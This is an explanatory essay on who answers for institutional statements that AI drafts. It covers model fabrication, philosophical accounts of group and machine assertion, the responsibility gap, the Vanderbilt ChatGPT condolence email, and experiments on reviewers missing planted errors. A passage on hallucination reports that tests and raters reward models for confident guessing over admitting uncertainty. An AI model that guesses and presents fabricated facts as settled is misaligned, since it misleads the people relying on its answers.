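# Accountability when AI drafts statements made on an institution's behalf

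## How an institution comes to say something

An institutional statement is a set of words that outsiders may treat as coming from an organisation rather than from an individual. Examples include a company's annual report, a tax office's letter and the refund policy on an airline's website. An organisation speaks only through people who write and talk for it, documents that carry its name, and machines, such as ticket kiosks and recorded phone menus, that pass on its terms. Since about 2023, language models have produced many of these words. They are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they generate text in response to an instruction.

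Only some of what staff say counts as the organisation's own statement. A council clerk who writes to a resident on council letterhead about a parking charge usually speaks for the council, but not when grumbling about the charge over lunch. Lawyers call the rule by which courts, or readers in general, treat words or acts as those of a particular person or organisation "attribution". Some of it rests on law, as when a statute requires directors to approve the company's accounts, but much of it is custom. Readers of a press release assume that the company named at the top stands behind it, whoever wrote it, and speechwriters and agencies relied on that assumption long before language models existed. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to model-written web pages, saying that an institution that publishes a model's phrasing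 implicitly endorses it as part of how it speaks to customers or constituents.

The discussion below refers to three parties. The issuer is the institution in whose name the text goes out. The signatory is the person who signs, approves or files it for the issuer. The supplier is the developer, vendor or consultant that provides the model, chatbot or finished draft.

### Two routes from the model to the public

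Model-written text reaches the public either as a reviewed draft, which a person approves before it goes out, or as a live answer, which a chatbot sends without a person's approval.

Suppose an employee of a water company uses a model to draft a notice about repairs. The employee types an instruction (the prompt) and pastes in the engineers' notes. If the notes are out of date, the error is already there, and if they omit the end date of the works, the model may make one up. The model's draft can also contain a figure that isn't in the notes, or say "will" where the engineers wrote "may". The employee then edits the draft, which removes mistakes but sometimes adds others, and if the employee asks the model to shorten the text, the new version may change a fact. The signatory reads and approves the result, often without the engineers' notes to hand, and this kind of review catches only some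 errors. Finally, someone publishes the notice, and may post the wrong version or leave a correct one online after the dates have changed.

A chatbot produces a live answer in seconds. When a customer types a question, the chatbot's software assembles one long text for the model to continue. The text begins with hidden instructions that the issuer or the supplier wrote in advance to set the chatbot's role and limits. The software then searches the issuer's documents and adds passages that seem to match, a step engineers call retrieval. The conversation so far and the new question come last. The model writes a continuation, and the software sends it to the customer, perhaps after an automatic filter.

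Each part of the process can introduce an error. The instructions may push the model to answer every question. The document store may contain both last year's policy and this year's, or the search may retrieve the rule for a different product. The customer may leave out a decisive fact or build a false assumption into the question. The model may also contradict a correct passage it was given. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 Canadian case about a chatbot's wrong answer on bereavement fares, the correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website.

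A reader can't tell from the finished sentence whether a wrong date came from an old web page or the model made it up.

### How a language model writes, and why it fabricates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this loop checks whether the finished sentence is true, unless the designers add a separate check such as a web search. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text so that it learns which strings of words are likely. In post-training, they use human ratings and tests to adjust its answers.

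Fabrication, often called hallucination, is false content that a model produces with no basis in its sources. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation. None gave the correct title or year, though every answer was specific enough to seem real.

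Their explanation starts from an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues test the sorter on a mixture, half of it true statements and half random errors, and prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

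Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the rate at which the sorter misclassifies statements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), V is the set of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. Where wrong statements far outnumber right ones, the second and third terms nearly vanish, and the model's error rate is at least roughly twice the sorter's. Birthdays fit this case, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects the name with the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Many facts that institutions state, such as a filing deadline or the fee for a permit, are also arbitrary and appear in few texts.

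The proof does not make fabrication inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to teach this restraint because most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Human ratings also encourage guessing, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

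A more pessimistic argument comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. It concludes that, if the proof is right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose fabrication instead of eliminating it. But the proof is about all possible inputs, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot errs on refund questions. The review also cites evidence that larger models have internal signals of their uncertainty, which a designer could use to make a chatbot decline to answer more often.

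Supplying documents reduces a model's errors but does not eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis extends to systems that search and retrieve. Some errors contradict the prompt itself. When asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", one model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A reviewer can find these errors by comparing the output with the prompt, but needs another source to find errors that contradict outside facts.

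### Causing, saying and answering for a false statement

People conflate five ideas when they talk about who is "responsible" for a false statement. Suppose a council officer asks a model to draft a letter to grant applicants. The model gives the deadline as 30 June instead of 31 May. The officer skims the letter and approves it, and the council posts it. A café owner then applies in mid-June and loses the grant.

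The model's output, the missing date in the prompt and the hasty reading all helped cause the error. A cause need not be at fault, and it can be a machine. The attributed speaker is the council, rather than the officer or the model's developer, because the letter went out under the council's name. Legal liability depends on whether a court would order someone to compensate the café owner. There may be nobody liable, since many legal systems restrict claims over careless official advice. Moral responsibility depends on who deserves blame. The officer may deserve some, and a manager who expected two hundred approved letters by noon may deserve more. The accountable person may be someone else, such as the head of the grants service, who never saw the letter but has to explain it to the council's audit committee.

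Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that an agent is accountable when a forum, meaning the person or body entitled to an explanation, can ask it for information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun finds all three elements in the Magna Carta of 1215, which allowed four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of armed force. Scholars disagree about which penalties belong to accountability. On one view Kun reports, only the penalty for refusing to answer does, and penalties for the conduct itself are a separate matter. Kun takes the broader view and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. He sees the purpose of accountability as steering future conduct, so a forum's judgment should lead to changes in the system.

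The audit committee can do all of this with the head of grants. It can ask for the prompt and the draft, argue about whether one quick reading was enough, and withdraw permission to use the model. All it can do with the model is ask questions. A model can generate an explanation of its output, but the explanation may be fabricated, and the model has no job or money to lose. Kun also stresses that the agent usually holds the information the forum needs. If the officer kept neither the prompt nor the draft, the committee has little to examine.

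### How much institutional text models write

The available estimates leave out chatbots. Researchers can count published documents, but a chatbot's live answer goes to one reader and leaves nothing on the open web to collect.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, studied press releases from companies and United Nations country teams, among other texts, from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated the share of sentences that a model had generated or substantially changed, beyond spelling and grammar. Their method estimates this share for a whole collection, not for single documents, by finding the mix of model-typical and human-typical word frequencies that best fits the text. In September 2024 the share was 23.8% on Newswire and 16.5% on PRNewswire, two services that distribute company announcements.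 For the UN releases it rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. Company releases from before ChatGPT already scored 2 to 3%, which is the method's false-alarm level. The paper's summary presents these figures as shares of releases, but they are shares of sentences, so the share of releases with some model-written text may well be higher.

The curves flattened in 2024. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether adoption had slowed or newer models had become harder to detect. On the web as a whole, growth has since sped up. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages and estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with the share rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, against 4.6 in the two years before. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*,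 a Pew Research Center study of English-language pages, arrive at a much lower 10% for July 2026, though at over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. The two surveys also differ by type of site:

| Web domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

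The Pew column shows the pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for both false alarms and misses, so their higher figures depend partly on how much model-written text they think detectors miss. Pew's .gov figure is also fragile because it rests on about five flagged pages out of 669. The surveys agree that commercial sites have the most model-written text and American government sites the least.

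Studies of official documents find low but rising levels of AI-generated text. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker helped fund the work. The share of text flagged was near zero in 2021 and averaged 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones in early 2026. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal, and White House science-policy releases showed none. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found at least one flagged paragraph in 15.5% of written statements in the British Parliament from early 2026. The same test flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. Only 2.1%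 of the 2026 statements looked model-written when judged as whole texts, which suggests that writers more often insert AI-generated passages than have a model write the entire statement.

Punctuation is weaker evidence of AI drafting. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, counted unspaced long dashes in 146,239 congressional press releases. These dashes are common in model output and rare in American press style. Their density roughly doubled in 2025 after four flat years, and it rose in offices that had been publishing throughout. But the study failed one of its own preregistered data checks, and new staff after the 2024 election could explain part of the rise. Fortune (2026) reports that the magazine Barron's did a similar count of the formula "it's not X, it's Y", which people also use without AI. Barron's found it in 208 documents in 2025, as it spread through corporate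 communications.

*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) detects AI text in only 105 of 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, or about 0.3%.

Readers rarely learn any of this from the texts. Suvanto and colleagues searched their British statements and a larger set of Swedish parliamentary motions for the names of popular models and related terms, and found none that disclosed the use of AI. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined material from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American office and report that campaigns with detectable AI content often do not disclose it.

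## Who is speaking when a model writes the words

### Animator, author and principal

In casual conversation, the person who talks also chooses the words and means them. Institutions often divide this work among several people. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman named each part. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the party whose position the words state and who is committed to what they say. A principal acts in some capacity, such as mayor or committee member, and often says "we" instead of "I".

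Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, illustrate the division with a press secretary, who may voice a speechwriter's words while the head of state bears social responsibility for them. The same three roles fit other institutional texts:

| Text | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press secretary's prepared statement | Press secretary | Speechwriter | Head of state |
| Ghostwritten speech | Politician | Speechwriter | Politician |
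| Form letter | Clerk and mailing software | Staff who wrote the template | The agency |
| Chatbot's live answer | Chatbot software | Mostly the model | The issuer, though some philosophers disagree |

An agency can send both form letters and a model's live answers without anyone writing them that day. Someone at the agency chose every sentence of the form letter in advance, and the software adds only a name and an amount, but a live answer may contain sentences that nobody there has ever read.

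Several parties can share a role. In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) argue that the BBC became a joint principal of the broadcast version of a 2025 lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman when, on legal advice, it cut a phrase. By the same reasoning, an issuer that writes a chatbot's instructions and filters its replies is more than a messenger. For scholarly writing, they conclude that a person who decides which generated text to keep and stand behind remains the principal, however much of the wording came from a model. American securities law has a similar but narrower idea, the "maker" of a statement, who has ultimate authority over it.

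### How a group asserts something

Goffman's scheme names the principal but doesn't explain how an organisation becomes one. Lackey (2017) offers an explanation in *Group Assertion*. Some groups assert things by acting together, like stranded tourists who spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. Far more often, a group asserts something through a spokesperson. Lackey's conditions for this are that the spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey the information through the content of what they say, must have authority to speak on that subject, and must be acting on that authority at the time.

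A group doesn't have to know what its spokesperson will say. Lackey imagines that the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A journalist asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson replies that smoking doesn't cause it. Philip Morris has then asserted that smoking doesn't cause the disease. If a careless spokesperson misremembers the board's view, the company has still asserted what she said and has to retract it. But a spokesperson speaks only for herself if she strays beyond the authorised subjects or uses her role to expose the company.

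Lackey developed this account partly against Kirk Ludwig, who compared spokespersons to money in 2014. A banknote works because people accept it, and Ludwig thought a spokesperson likewise needs acceptance from both the group and the audience. In Lackey's counterexample, a police chief in a sexist town has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and chooses a woman, Jane, whom officers and residents refuse to accept. Lackey holds that Jane still speaks for the department, because its rules give her the authority. If Lackey is right, an issuer can't disown a spokesperson's statement just because the public didn't take her seriously.

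A reviewed draft fits Lackey's conditions well because the signatory means to convey its contents and has the authority to do so. If the signatory misses a fabricated date, the false statement is still the institution's, as it would be if a careless spokesperson had made it.

A live answer fits Lackey's account badly because no person intends to convey it. She discusses a similar case in a footnote. Three committee members each enter a different claim into a computer system, which combines the claims and publishes a conclusion that no member has seen. Lackey denies that the committee has, strictly speaking, asserted the conclusion. She points out that the members could learn it by reading their own report. But Philip Morris executives could also learn the company's line on the unfamiliar disease by watching the press conference, and Lackey counts that line as the company's assertion. Her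 denial therefore rests on the requirement that a person intend the message.

Other philosophers dispute the account more broadly. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that it can't distinguish assertions from other speech acts, or lying from misleading. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division of group assertion into coordinated and spokesperson assertion, which Lackey, Ludwig and Marsili accept.

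### Whether a model can assert anything

If no person asserts a live answer, the model itself might be asserting it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current models can't make assertions. They hold that an asserter's output must have the function of describing the world, and that the people the asserter deals with must be able to sanction it. They accept that a model may meet the first requirement if its developer has trained it to give correct answers.

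Williams and Bayne (2024) divide the sanction requirement into three parts in *Chatting with Bots*. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn compare a chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it has no interests that a bad reputation could damage.

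Williams and Bayne think this view is too strict. Unlike thermometers, chatbots defend their claims, give reasons and withdraw errors. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, and suggest the term "proto-assertion" for speech that has some but not all features of assertion. Even if they are right, a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot still needs someone else to remedy it.

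*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers avoiding the dispute by calling the model's output "quasi-assertion" and asking whether it passes on knowledge in the same way as assertion does. An airport announcement seems to inform travellers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. But Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that if machines can't be responsible, this affects when their output can give people a reason to believe something. On that view, travellers need some reason to trust the airport that runs the computer.

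Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposes that a machine can compose original messages while a person or company takes ultimate responsibility for them. Nickel calls this proxy speech and compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour. She chooses the brand and does the talking, but questions about the purchase go to him. Proxy speech can also be insincere by design, as Nickel would say of a navigation system's directions if a coffee chain paid engineers to make it misstate the fastest route so that drivers passed its shops.

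Nickel foresaw that companies might exploit the arrangement. In his example, an automated system sells airline tickets at old prices, and the company says the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. He replies that legal and institutional norms partly determine who is responsible. Proxy speech is therefore a way of assigning responsibility, and a society can adopt it whatever it decides about machine minds.

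Critics doubt that it covers every chatbot. Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal. They allow that the idea works better where a police department adopts everything its automated system says about traffic fines, though they think even this understates what advanced chatbots do. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a home assistant that adapts to its owner. If it wrongly says the sun is shining, Löhr argues, neither Amazon nor anyone else owes the owner an apology. But if the owner orders chocolate through the assistant and gets socks, Amazon does owe one. A bank's chatbot that explains the bank's own fees is much closer to the chocolate order than to the weather report, so Löhr's objection does little to free the bank of responsibility.

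### The responsibility gap

Even if the issuer is the principal, it can seem unfair to blame anyone there for a sentence that nobody chose. Andreas Matthias made the general case in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before today's chatbots. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can predict or control what a learning machine does on a particular occasion.
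3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does on that occasion.

The idea that responsibility requires control comes from everyday practice. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what to expect from a product's instructions, even unwritten ones, and this gives them control.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement because their behaviour comes from examples and experience. He imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this, since the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias adds that people often can't supervise such machines, which may work too fast or have more information than the operator, and that society won't give them up.

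The model behind an institution's chatbot usually doesn't learn while in use, because its developer fixes its parameters before release. Its answers are still hard to predict, since they depend on the customer's wording, the documents retrieved and the random choice of tokens.

The second premise fails for most reviewed drafts. The signatory doesn't need to predict the model's text, because they can read it before it goes out and correct it or refuse to sign. Matthias himself considers this kind of check for software that diagnoses lung cancer. He calls having an expert check each result the "trivial solution" and sets it aside only because the software is meant for places without an expert.

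Signatories sometimes have little control, though, like the council officer who had two hundred letters to approve by noon. Blaming that officer may create what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a system they barely control. The manager who set the quota had control and could have foreseen that hurried readers would miss errors.

The second premise is stronger for a live answer if the outcome in question is one exact sentence, because no employee chose or expected that sentence. But the issuer decided to use a chatbot and chose which questions it could answer, which documents it was given and when it would pass a customer to staff. The issuer can also test the chatbot to estimate how often it is wrong.

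Matthias argues that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, doesn't help to assign responsibility because it is no guarantee against error. That standard is too strict. If a mail-order pharmacy knows that one parcel in a thousand contains the wrong pills, but not which one, most people would still hold it responsible for continuing to send parcels unchecked. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this "a different point". It matters a great deal for chatbots, because somebody decided to put the chatbot in front of the public and can explain that decision.

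Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Löhr reports that Tigard, and Köhler and colleagues, see many of the standard examples as accidents for which nobody should expect a culprit. This argument fits the lift better than the chatbot, because the issuer invited customers to rely on the chatbot's answers. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility simply by performing a speech act. An issuer might try this by announcing that it accepts responsibility for whatever its chatbot tells customers.

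Who is responsible also depends on what "responsible" means. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, separates liability for one's acts from a duty of care and a duty to justify one's conduct. An employee who had no control over a sentence may be excused from blame for it, but the institution that issued it still has to look after the chatbot and explain why it used one.

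### The Peabody message

When a person reads a model's draft, agrees with it and signs it, responsibility for it can look settled. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) takes this view of academic articles, arguing that journals need not know who composed a text as long as it has a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts the consequences.

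A message from Vanderbilt University is a hard case for this view. On 16 February 2023, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, the university's education school, emailed its community about a shooting that had killed three students at Michigan State University. NBC Palm Springs' *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to write mass shooting email* (2023) quotes a line in smaller type at the end of the email: "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". Academics normally use "personal communication" to cite a letter or conversation. NBC Palm Springs reports that the email had three signatories, while HuffPost reports two.

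After Vanderbilt's Peabody EDI Office used ChatGPT to write an email about the Michigan State shooting, Laith Kayat, a student whose sister attended Michigan State, called it a "sick and twisted irony" to have a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The next evening, associate dean Nicole Joseph apologised for "poor judgment" (*Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, The Vanderbilt Hustler, 2023). She wrote that the office believed in the email's message of inclusivity, but that using ChatGPT in a time of sorrow contradicted the college's values. *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* (Castillo, 2023) reports that two associate deans then stepped back from their duties.

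The people who vouched for the email faced consequences, but readers found no evidence in it that anyone had thought about the dead and the grieving. A notice about fees only needs to get the fees right, while a condolence is also supposed to show that the sender has thought about the loss. A person can approve a finished text without doing so.

People accept ghostwritten condolences and printed sympathy cards, so outside authorship can't be the whole explanation. A ghostwriter at least thinks about the event on the sender's behalf, and someone who buys a card often adds a few words. The content of Vanderbilt's email was also weak. CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* reports that many found it impersonal. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, citing the Washington Post, notes that it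 named no Vanderbilt services that students could contact for support. The generic wording and the ChatGPT credit appeared in the same email, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the anger.

The office therefore became accountable for the email by endorsing it, but endorsement couldn't supply the attention readers expected. The office was blamed for the generated text and got little credit for the kind sentiments in it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that generated text creates this kind of imbalance more generally.

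### Judgments that nobody owns

The Peabody office disclosed its use of ChatGPT and was penalized for it. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a position paper for an October workshop, Ye (2026) argues that such penalties encourage people to hide their use of AI, and that disclosure wouldn't solve the main problem. That problem is "unowned judgment," where AI shapes a claim, evaluation or decision that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

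Ye develops the argument through two cases. In 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference, offered reviewers two sets of rules, one banning language models and the other allowing their use for comprehension and polishing. The organisers used hidden prompts to look for breaches of the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye objects that detecting the use of a model doesn't show whether the reviewer could defend the criticism. The second case comes from interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI for drafting and translation but often hid this from colleagues, who might think them lazy.

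Ye rightly concludes from these cases that a record of who contributed what can provide evidence about accountability but can't determine it. Suppose two reviewers submit the same model-written objection. One has checked it against the paper, and the other doesn't understand it. Their contribution records could be identical, yet only the first owns the judgment in Ye's sense. Both still have to answer for the objection, because the conference asked each of them for a review.

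A person's role determines whether they have to answer for a statement, while their understanding determines whether they can. Ye tends to conflate the two. Scientific authorship already shows that someone can contribute to a text without answering for it. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* argues that AI can't answer for a paper, but that science doesn't require human authors to do so either.

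Contribution records can still be strong evidence. A signatory who approved a ten-page draft four seconds after opening it almost certainly hadn't made its judgments their own. Asking people what they contributed may be less reliable, since Ye cites research in which users didn't always recognise the smaller decisions that AI had shaped.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", where a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. For a news story, these might cover the factual framing and the interpretation of sources. Ye doesn't test the idea, and a hurried person signing off could tick a box at every checkpoint without understanding the text. When a chatbot answers live, nobody can do any of this before the answer appears. The checkpoints would have to come earlier, when someone decides which questions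 the chatbot may answer and which documents it may use.

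## How well human review catches errors in drafts

Some disclosure laws exempt AI-written text that a person has reviewed, and a signatory who misses an error may face sanctions. In experiments, though, reviewers often miss errors in such text, and a wrong suggestion can lead people into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

### What a reviewer has to do

To fix the wrong deadline in the letter to grant applicants, the council officer had to notice that the date might be wrong, check it against an independent source such as the published grant rules, and correct the letter without adding a new error. Asking the model to confirm the date wouldn't have been enough, because it could have repeated its mistake.

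Fluent text makes doubtful claims harder to notice. People who are unsure of a fact often write about it vaguely or clumsily, which warns the reader, but a model can state a wrong date as smoothly as a right one. Omissions are even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that the reader has to notice that something is missing, with nothing on the page to correct.

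Time pressure and high volume mostly affect whether reviewers look for a source. Reading a letter takes seconds, but checking it against the rules might take three minutes, so two hundred letters would take ten hours. An officer who has only the morning will look up only the few claims that seem odd. If the last fifty drafts were accurate, even those searches start to feel like wasted effort. Hurried people also compare and correct badly. They may misread a date as the one they expected, or improve the tone of a paragraph and leave a false statement in it.

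According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI output more as it becomes harder to corroborate. If the same is true of letters, reviewers will tend to trust a draft's claims more when those claims are hard to check.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in the use of software that advises doctors. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person accepts something false, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem that the machine missed. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) applies this distinction to AI-assisted writing. The officer who approves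 the wrong deadline commits an error of commission. If the draft also left out a form that applicants must attach, approving it would be an error of omission.

In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

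Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each of the four faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each draft and still left the error in. Only one doctor caught and corrected all four errors. Just five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis case, although the child had textbook signs of it. These doctors knew enough to catch that error without looking anything up, so most of them probably didn't notice it.

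Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. The simulation had no comparison group writing replies unaided, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made without the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%. The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed to these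 drops, though the study had no group that started with unreliable suggestions.

The radiologists were choosing a category rather than reviewing prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent prose makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Wrong suggestions and good staff

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a public office's work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

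The caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which gave at most two wrong suggestions in 45, answered 76% correctly. But wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, especially on easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got about three-quarters of the easy questions right, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by roughly two-thirds. Only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

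The caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate a chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions however accurate it was. They also rejected many correct suggestions, and even those with a flawless chatbot got only 65% of the hard questions right. A reviewer who can't judge a draft's reliability will both approve errors and wrongly change true statements.

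*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people using a chatbot to look up information. Those who trusted chatbots more did worse when its answer was wrong. Training doesn't fully protect people from such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 85% on average, while those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

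Some of the older evidence for automation bias is weaker than it looks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence or none. This is a fair objection to the older laboratory work, but it applies less to the newer experiments by Biro and Gosciak, in which doctors and caseworkers did something close to their own jobs. Even in those experiments, though, no patient or applicant would suffer from a careless answer.

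### Where review holds up

Review can work very well. *For the record* reports that review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers had two advantages. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, which makes the error easier to notice, and a doctor who was in the room can check the note against memory. A council officer who approves a letter about an unfamiliar case has neither advantage.

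Doctors in ordinary practice also seem less willing to send AI drafts than Biro's participants were. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies to patients, most of which used models that are now old. In three live trials, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of these they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. The review also includes a small simulation in which retina specialists who worked from AI drafts produced better answers overall than either the specialists or the models alone, and reported saving time.

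*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that clinicians often change names, drug doses and details of tests, which shows that they read for substance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a live trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which is good evidence that they weren't simply copying its assessments. But neither study planted errors, so they can't show how many errors clinicians missed.

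Careful review also uses some of the time that AI drafting saves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. An institution that adopts drafting software to save staff time may therefore be tempted to cut back on review.

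### An invented example with 10,000 letters

Even a small error rate matters when an institution sends many letters. All the figures in this example are invented. An agency uses a model to draft 10,000 letters a year, and 3% of the drafts contain a material error, meaning one that could change what the recipient does. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors. The number of faulty letters that go out is

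letters × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 120

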